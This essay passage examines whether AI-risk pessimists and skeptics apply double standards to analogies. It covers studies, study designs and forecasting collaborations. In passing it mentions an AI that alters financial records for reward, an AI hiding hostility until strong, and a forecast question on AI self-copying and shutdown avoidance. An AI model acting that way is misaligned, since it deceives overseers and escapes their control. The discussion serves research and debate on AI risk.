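The closest study to a comparison of the two camps covers arguments in general. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyze what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast. A September 2026 version covers episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The study found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

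Koçak and colleagues then had the models compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments and look for conflicts. Claims about causes and forecasts made up about two thirds of the underlying disagreements on existential risk but only about 40 percent of the premises. Claims about current facts made up a much smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises. This fits the disputes over analogies, in which people usually agree that electricity needed wires or that dogs were bred, but disagree about whether that difference from AI matters.

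Some of the premises are themselves analogies. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AIs much as spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compared permanent control of superintelligence, which he thinks is impossible, to a perpetual motion machine. He also said that an existential risk offers no second chance. The models classified this as conflicting with LeCun's appeal to history, since earlier countermeasures may have worked only because people could recover from the first attack.

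But Yampolskiy may not have been answering LeCun. The models combine arguments from separate interviews, including some by people who never spoke to each other, so the method compares two people's arguments, not two judgments by the same person. Its summaries also omit the host's side of the conversation, which may include analogies that the guests were asked to judge. Koçak and colleagues do not assess whether any premise is sound.

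One result might hint that listeners treat the two sides unequally. Across all AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length. If so, they may have expected tougher questions. But an argument can also be longer because it describes more steps between an AI's training and a catastrophe.

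### Liberals and conservatives

Political psychology has better figures on whether opposing camps are equally biased. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2019) combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants in total, that tested whether people rate the same information more favorably when it supports their politics. The correlation between whether information supported participants' politics and how favorably they rated it averaged 0.245, where 0 would mean no bias. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, which is not a significant difference.

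A correlation of 0.245 is modest. If equal numbers of people see the welcome and unwelcome versions, and their ratings follow a bell curve, someone who sees the welcome version gives a higher rating than someone who sees the unwelcome one about 64 percent of the time. Without any bias, the figure would be 50 percent.

In *False Equivalence*, Jonathan Baron and John Jost (2019) object to this conclusion. They argue that the original researchers chose topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between liberals and conservatives. They also think other research shows that liberals reason better on average. More basically, they argue that the experiments do not measure irrational bias at all, because they lack the standard of accuracy or consistency needed to call a judgment biased.

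That last objection has merit, since people with different prior beliefs can reasonably rate the same argument differently. The figures therefore measure unequal ratings, some of which may be justified. But the objection does not itself favor liberals, because it also applies to a finding that one side was more biased than the other.

The meta-analysis gives some reason to start by expecting similar levels of bias on both sides of the AI debate. It is weak evidence, because AI pessimists and skeptics do not correspond to liberals and conservatives, and writers who have argued about AI for years may not behave like volunteers in an experiment. A correlation of 0.245 also cannot be converted into the share of rejected analogies that involve a double standard.

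### Criticizing an ally's analogy

People on both sides sometimes criticize comparisons popular among their allies. Those who fear AI often compare it to dangerous pathogens, and the 2023 extinction statement mentions pandemics. But one writer who thinks AI risk is growing much faster than efforts to manage it argued that the differences between the two dangers are more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which medicine understands fairly well, but AI could also attack computer networks, infrastructure and governments. AI also has few protections comparable to laboratory safety standards or the international ban on biological weapons.

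A commenter objected that the writer condemned the comparison to biorisk too broadly. The writer replied that the post allowed for limited uses, and offered to change the title to say that biorisk is "often" an unhelpful analogy.

The writer does correct allies here, but this is limited evidence of fairness because every difference the writer names makes AI look harder to manage than disease. A pessimist can therefore drop the comparison and remain just as alarmed. Criticizing the comparison for making AI look too dangerous would have been stronger evidence.

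Some people have questioned analogies that favor their own side. Byrnes and Christiano both work on making AI safe, yet found the evolution analogy weak or unhelpful, and Narayanan and Kapoor set a limit on their own comparison of AI with electricity.

Researchers who use the nuclear analogy also criticize it. Hatz found that the writers she reviewed often point out the differences between AI and nuclear technology themselves. Sastry and colleagues recommend controlling advanced chips somewhat as governments control nuclear fuel, but they admit that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Zaidi and Dafoe warn about drawing lessons from a single historical case, and Ord points out that we cannot tell from history what would have happened otherwise.

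These admissions refute the claim that each side protects all its own analogies. They do not show how often people protect their analogies, partly because academic authors are expected to list the limits of their work. Someone can write carefully about the weaknesses of the nuclear comparison and still reject the electricity comparison for a weakness that both share. A useful count would have to include the times when people had reason to criticize an ally's analogy and did not.

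### A study that could answer the question

To measure how often each side applies a double standard, researchers could choose the texts before looking for examples. They might list the books, essays and interviews about AI risk from a certain period, then draw some at random from each side. They should publish the rules for choosing texts and judging cases in advance, so that nobody can change them after seeing the results.

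Academic journals alone would be a poor source for comparing the two sides. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that hardly any scholarly publications systematically defend a position against the existential risk arguments of people such as Hinton. Skeptics often make their case in interviews and essays instead. The podcast that Koçak and colleagues studied had fairly similar numbers of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, but one host chose its guests.

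The researchers would then look for episodes in which an author rejects one analogy and relies on another, and coders, the people who classify the cases, would apply the five-step test to each one. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues for nuclear comparisons over comparisons with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press. This would count as only one episode, because the paper gives one reason for rejecting all three. Counting it three times would give too much weight to writers who list many analogies.

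Coders should not know which camp an author belongs to, since they may have the same biases as the people they judge. Removing names is not enough, because someone who rejects the chimpanzee analogy is probably a skeptic. One coder could see only the objection and write down the general rule behind it. Another could see that rule and the analogy the author favors, with the conclusion described neutrally as a claim about what AI will probably do. The researchers could then ask coders to guess each author's camp, and distrust the results if the guesses were right much more than half the time.

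At least two people should code every episode, and the study should report how much more often they agree than they would by chance. Suppose each coder finds a double standard in 30 percent of episodes. If they guessed at random at that rate, they would agree 58 percent of the time. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, they beat chance by 22 percentage points out of a possible 42, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52. With a kappa that low, much of the result would still be open to dispute.

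High agreement may be hard to reach. In the podcast study's comparisons on existential risk, the first two models both found the final version of a conflict 74 percent of the time, but they placed it at exactly the same point in the arguments only 60 percent of the time. Judging whether a double standard is justified is harder than finding a conflict. Human coders would need practice on texts outside the sample, and a third person could settle their disagreements.

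### How many episodes would it take?

Suppose one side applies a double standard in 40 percent of its episodes and the other in 25 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and at most a 5 percent chance of reporting one when there is none. The standard sample-size formula uses the two rates, their average of 32.5 percent, and the constants 0.84 and 1.96, which correspond to the 80 percent and 5 percent chances.

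1. The random variation expected if both sides had the average rate contributes 1.96 × √(2 × 0.325 × 0.675), or about 1.298.
2. The variation expected at the two actual rates contributes 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.549.
3. The number of episodes needed on each side is (1.298 + 0.549)² / (0.40 − 0.25)², or about 152.

Smaller differences would require many more episodes.

| Rates on the two sides | Episodes needed per side |
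|---|---|
| 40 and 25 percent | 152 |
| 40 and 30 percent | 356 |
| 40 and 35 percent | 1,471 |

Coding mistakes would also increase the number of episodes the study needs. If coders correctly classify 80 percent of the double standards and 80 percent of the other episodes, true rates of 40 and 25 percent will appear as 44 and 35 percent. The study would then need about 462 episodes on each side.

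The formula assumes that episodes are independent, but several by the same author are not. The podcast study had a similar problem, because it made thousands of pairs from fewer than 200 conclusions. It estimated that, on existential risk, disagreements about causes were 11.5 percentage points more common than expected. If every pair were independent, the uncertainty range would be 10.6 to 12.4 points. Allowing for repeated conclusions made the range about six times as wide, from 6.4 to 16.9 points.

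If the researchers collect five episodes from each author, and the correlation between verdicts on the same author is 0.3, they would need 2.2 times as many episodes, or about 335 per side, from 67 authors. Finding that many skeptics and pessimists who have each published five suitable judgments may be difficult. Taking one or two episodes each from more people would be more efficient.

### The same flaw with the opposite conclusion

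Even a well-designed count could not fully separate bias from differences between the analogies. If pessimists faced worse analogies than skeptics, they might have better reasons to reject them. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving people the same flawed analogy with opposite conclusions.

For example, participants could read about a family that raises one animal of a species nobody has kept before. In one version, the animal attacks its owners after ten gentle years, and the writer concludes that AI will probably turn on its developers. In the other, the animal stays gentle all its life, and the writer concludes that AI will probably stay friendly. In both versions, the writer infers what is probable from a single animal. A lion would be a worse choice because participants already know that lions are dangerous and could reasonably find the attack more typical.

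The researchers would tell participants about this flaw and ask how seriously it weakens the argument, on a scale from 0 to 10. If pessimists gave it an average of 5 in the alarming version and 7 in the reassuring one, while skeptics gave it 7 and 6, the gap would be two points for pessimists and one for skeptics. Prior beliefs about AI could justify different opinions of the conclusions, but not of how much one animal can show.

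If each person reads only one version, the experiment measures each camp's average bias. To count the individuals who apply a double standard, researchers would have to show the same people both versions, preferably weeks apart and among other arguments, so that participants do not notice the match and adjust their answers.

A second group could read the same stories without being told about the flaw, then list any problems they see. If people judge the flaw equally in both versions when told about it, but otherwise notice it mainly in the version they dislike, they are biased in how hard they search for flaws. If they excuse it in the version they like even when told about it, they are applying a different standard.

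## What rules would make scrutiny more even?

People have proposed several rules for making scrutiny more even, most of them in the discussion of Barnett's 2024 essay. Nobody seems to have tested whether they work, but we can compare what each would prevent and what drawbacks it would have.

| Rule | What it would prevent | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Argue from detailed models, and search a whole reference class before using an analogy as evidence | Picking the one animal that suits a conclusion | Much more work, and few models exist of AI that nobody has built |
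| Judge the point, not the thing compared | Objections to differences that don't affect the conclusion | Speakers may leave the point vague, or change it after criticism |
| Let models and uncontroversial reference classes override analogies | A vivid image outweighing better evidence | People may call their favorite comparison a model |
| Answer an analogy with a counter-analogy, then compare the two | One image setting the terms of a debate | Both sides may trade images and never compare them |
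| Present a rival analogy beside one's own | Silence about cases that point the other way | Longer texts, and writers may choose a weak rival |

### Models instead of analogies

Barnett accused pessimists of testing reassuring analogies harder than their own, but his remedy applies to everyone. He accepts analogies that explain a new idea or convey how someone pictures AI, as long as nobody treats them as arguments. If an analogy is supposed to show how often something happens, he wants the speaker to search for every relevant case. He wants people who make precise claims to reason mainly from evidence and models of how AI works.

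Cotra's example of an AI model that alters financial records comes close to this. A critic can dispute any step in it, from what earns a reward to what the AI learns. With the chimpanzee analogy, listeners have to work out what in AI corresponds to the animal's temper.

One commenter asked how anyone could reason about something that does not exist yet without using analogies. Another warned that if people have to justify using a form of argument, they mostly stop using it, even where it would help.

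A third participant claimed not to rely much on analogies about AI risk. When someone replied that one of the participant's posts was full of analogies, the participant answered that they could restate each argument without the analogy, for instance in pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. This suggests a less demanding version of Barnett's rule, in which speakers may use any analogy if they can restate the argument without it when asked. Yudkowsky and Soares could restate their dragon analogy as the claim that an AI may hide its hostility until it is strong, and critics could then address that claim directly.

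### Thane Ruthenis and the hidden children

Thane Ruthenis, a reader, objected that Barnett's own picture of AIs "born directly into our society" implicitly compares them to human children. Ruthenis pointed out that the idea of AIs befriending hundreds of millions of people would have sounded alarming if the passage had begun by describing incomprehensible alien minds. On this view, the reassurance came from the unstated comparison, not from any argument that people could control AI.

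Ruthenis thought an implied analogy was worse than an open one. If someone says that AI is like a child, opponents can immediately ask how children differ from AI. If the comparison is only implied, readers may mistake it for a technical argument, and critics may feel obliged to write a long technical reply. Discouraging open analogies could lead people to use implied ones instead.

Barnett replied that he had set the passage apart as a picture, not an argument. This is a fair answer to the charge that he contradicted himself, because he used the picture to explain why other people's analogies frustrated him, not to prove that AI would be safe. It is a weaker answer to the broader worry, since most writers don't label their pictures. Testing for a double standard also requires two comparisons that a reader can identify, so a strict ban could remove the analogies that are easiest to test and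 leave the hardest ones.

Ruthenis also asked for a message about AI risk that was short, vivid, easy for the public to understand and free of analogies, and doubted that one was possible. Barnett said he should not have to supply a complete model of the problem to criticize analogies. Ruthenis agreed, but said an example would prove that Barnett was not demanding the impossible. People could ask anyone who proposes a strict standard for an example that meets it, because a standard that nobody can meet is likely to be enforced only against opponents.

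### Judging the point

Another commenter blamed people who object to a speaker's choice of comparison without considering the speaker's point. Nora Belrose had compared language models to mattresses, and the commenter said it would be annoying if someone replied that nobody can sleep on a language model. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, although the two are very different. The commenter argued that if people unfairly reject Barnett's comparisons of AI with domesticated animals, the solution is to stop policing such choices rather than to police comparisons with aliens as well.

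This rule works only if the speaker has a clear point. To ensure this, *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* suggests saying "this aspect of AI is like X" instead of "AI is like X." For example, some critics call language models "stochastic parrots" because they reproduce patterns in their training text. The comparison fairly describes what the first stage of training rewards, but it is a poor guide to the models' abilities. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 was only slightly better at predicting text than a smaller version, giving the correct next piece a probability of roughly 17.7 percent instead of 14 percent. Yet it subtracted three-digit numbers correctly 94.2 percent of the time, compared with 9.2 percent for the smaller one.

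The author also tests a metaphor they favor, that AI training resembles human learning. The metaphor suggests that AI should benefit greatly from studying easy material before hard material, as children do, but the author had not yet seen a convincing demonstration of this. The metaphor may still be right about other aspects of training.

### Ranking analogies and pairing them

One participant proposed that people may use analogies freely, but should treat them as weak evidence and let models and reference classes override them. The participant considered a reference class good to the extent that it is uncontroversial. If opponents can keep answering one reference class with another, which the participant called "reference class tennis", they are in effect exchanging analogies.

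Most reference classes for an AI catastrophe are controversial, so in practice this rule would mostly favor models. But a model deserves priority only if its assumptions are better supported than the analogy. Erdil and Besiroglu's model of explosive growth is far more detailed than a comparison with the steam engine, but it depends on a threshold that nobody has measured.

The same participant would let people answer an analogy with a counter-analogy, if they keep it brief and then discuss how each analogy resembles AI. This is roughly what happened with the chimpanzee and golden retriever analogies. Comparing them helped show that the dispute was partly about how training works.

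Chris Leong wanted writers, at least in longer texts, to present a plausible rival to their own analogy, then explain why theirs is better or where between the two they think AI lies. Leong thought that giving up analogies would be a losing strategy, because most people need something concrete.

Of these rules, Leong's does the most to reduce one-sided searching, because it requires writers to look for at least one comparison that points the other way. However, the writer still chooses that comparison. Although Cotra discussed Google Maps in good faith, Barnett complained that informed optimists do not think of AI that way. The rule would work better if writers took the comparison from an opponent's published work. Pope went further in one respect by stating how much weight he gave to human learning and to evolution, so readers could see and challenge what he was relying on.

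### Choosing what to count

Counting every case in a reference class makes it harder to remember only the striking ones. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* recommends reference classes partly because they counter the biases of storytelling. But it uses two classes to study the largest risks facing society, one of events that killed a significant fraction of humanity and one of species extinctions, and counting the cases in each cannot show which class AI belongs to.

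Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied the method to AI more capable than humans, though he acknowledged that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. He collected sets of events that an AI catastrophe might resemble and used them to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or take control of humanity's resources. The estimates for control of resources range from 5 to 60 percent, depending on the set of events, and average about 16 to 26 percent.

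A skeptic could quote the 5 percent and a pessimist the 60 percent, and both could truthfully claim to have used a reference class. Averaging the estimates helps only if people agree on how to weight the classes. With just the two extreme estimates, the average is 16 percent if the lower one gets 80 percent of the weight and 49 percent if the higher one does.

Even with one class, someone has to decide whether the danger recurs every year, like an asteroid strike, or arises once, when people first build the technology. A yearly risk of 0.5 percent adds up to about 32 percent over 77 years, whereas a one-time risk stays at 0.5 percent. Freitas-Groff offered his figures as starting points for readers to adjust, and his own final estimates were higher. His method leaves room for selective choices, but it makes them visible to critics.

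CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is often the wrong way to describe AI risk, because the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and two sides do not, but you know nothing about the other three. The chance of rolling a star is then at least one in six and at most four in six. Reporting a lower and an upper bound for AI risk in the same way would make it harder to present a selective estimate as the only reasonable one, though people would still have to agree on which reference classes to consider.

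### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

Researchers can ask opponents to check each other instead of relying on writers to police themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) summarizes a project that tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events), and two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were all experts, and the researchers found them through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the effective altruism community.

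The project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group. On each call, both people had to summarize the other's views, then look for events that would change their minds.

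The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Estimated chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10 percent | 0.12 percent |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54 percent | 0.46 percent |
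| Concerned participants, median | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| Concerned participants, mean | 28.4 percent | 23.8 percent |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but not entirely because of the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. The skeptics' median rose but their mean fell, so they did not clearly move toward the concerned group.

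Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the gap, because Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups could summarize each other's arguments well. The concerned group began its summary of its own position by saying that human survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. However, one reader of the results noticed that the skeptics' summary of that position left this out.

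The groups also started from different reference classes. The skeptics gave weight to how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned participants gave weight to species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often such extinctions happened. Barnett's rule should produce this kind of correction, though this is only one case.

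Even that rate depends on which species people count. Suppose humans reach a continent with 10 species of large mammals and 90 of small ones, and 7 of the large species and 2 of the small ones die out. The extinction rate is 70 percent for the large mammals but 9 percent for all the mammals. To choose between these figures, a forecaster has to decide whether humans facing AI are more like mammoths or mice, so the choice again depends on an analogy.

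### Saying in advance what would change your mind

The project was more successful at identifying evidence that both sides considered relevant. One of its best questions was whether, by the end of 2030, the testing organization METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated the risk if the answer was yes and if it was no. The table shows the estimates of a skeptic and a concerned participant, whom the researchers called Blake and Yael.

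| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15 percent | 31.5 percent |
| Risk of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20 percent | 22.9 percent |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22 percent | 30.5 percent |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196 percent | 19.4 percent |

If testers found something, the gap between Blake and Yael would widen from about 23 to 30 percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more. If they found nothing, the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

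Such forecasts can still prevent one kind of double standard. Yael's current estimate should equal the average of her two later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, and it does, since 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 is about 22.9. If she had said that her estimate would rise after either answer, the inconsistency would have been obvious. Writing down both estimates beforehand would also expose anyone who treats both good and bad behavior by an AI as signs of danger.

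Another question asked whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would, by 2030, halve their own estimates of the risk. That would greatly reassure the concerned participants, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered said it would not change their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two groups largely distrusted each other's analyses.

The project was small, and the researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly, so it does not show how ordinary readers would respond to the same arguments. The researchers also did not record how participants treated each other's analogies. The participants could have judged every comparison fairly and still disagreed because of their other beliefs.

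### What later work has added

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters in an earlier and larger tournament, held in 2022, also did little to change each other's views. The tournament lasted four months and gave participants incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

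If that explanation is right, scoring forecasts soon after people make them should encourage more even scrutiny. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. These results give neither group a reason to dismiss the other's judgment, though accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2100 will be.

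Opponents in other fields have had somewhat more success. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had done research with people they disagreed with. In about 34 percent of the answers, scholars reported that someone's beliefs had changed. In 24 percent they reported no change, and in 41 percent they said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Pessimists and skeptics could likewise try to agree on which conclusions about AI each analogy can support.
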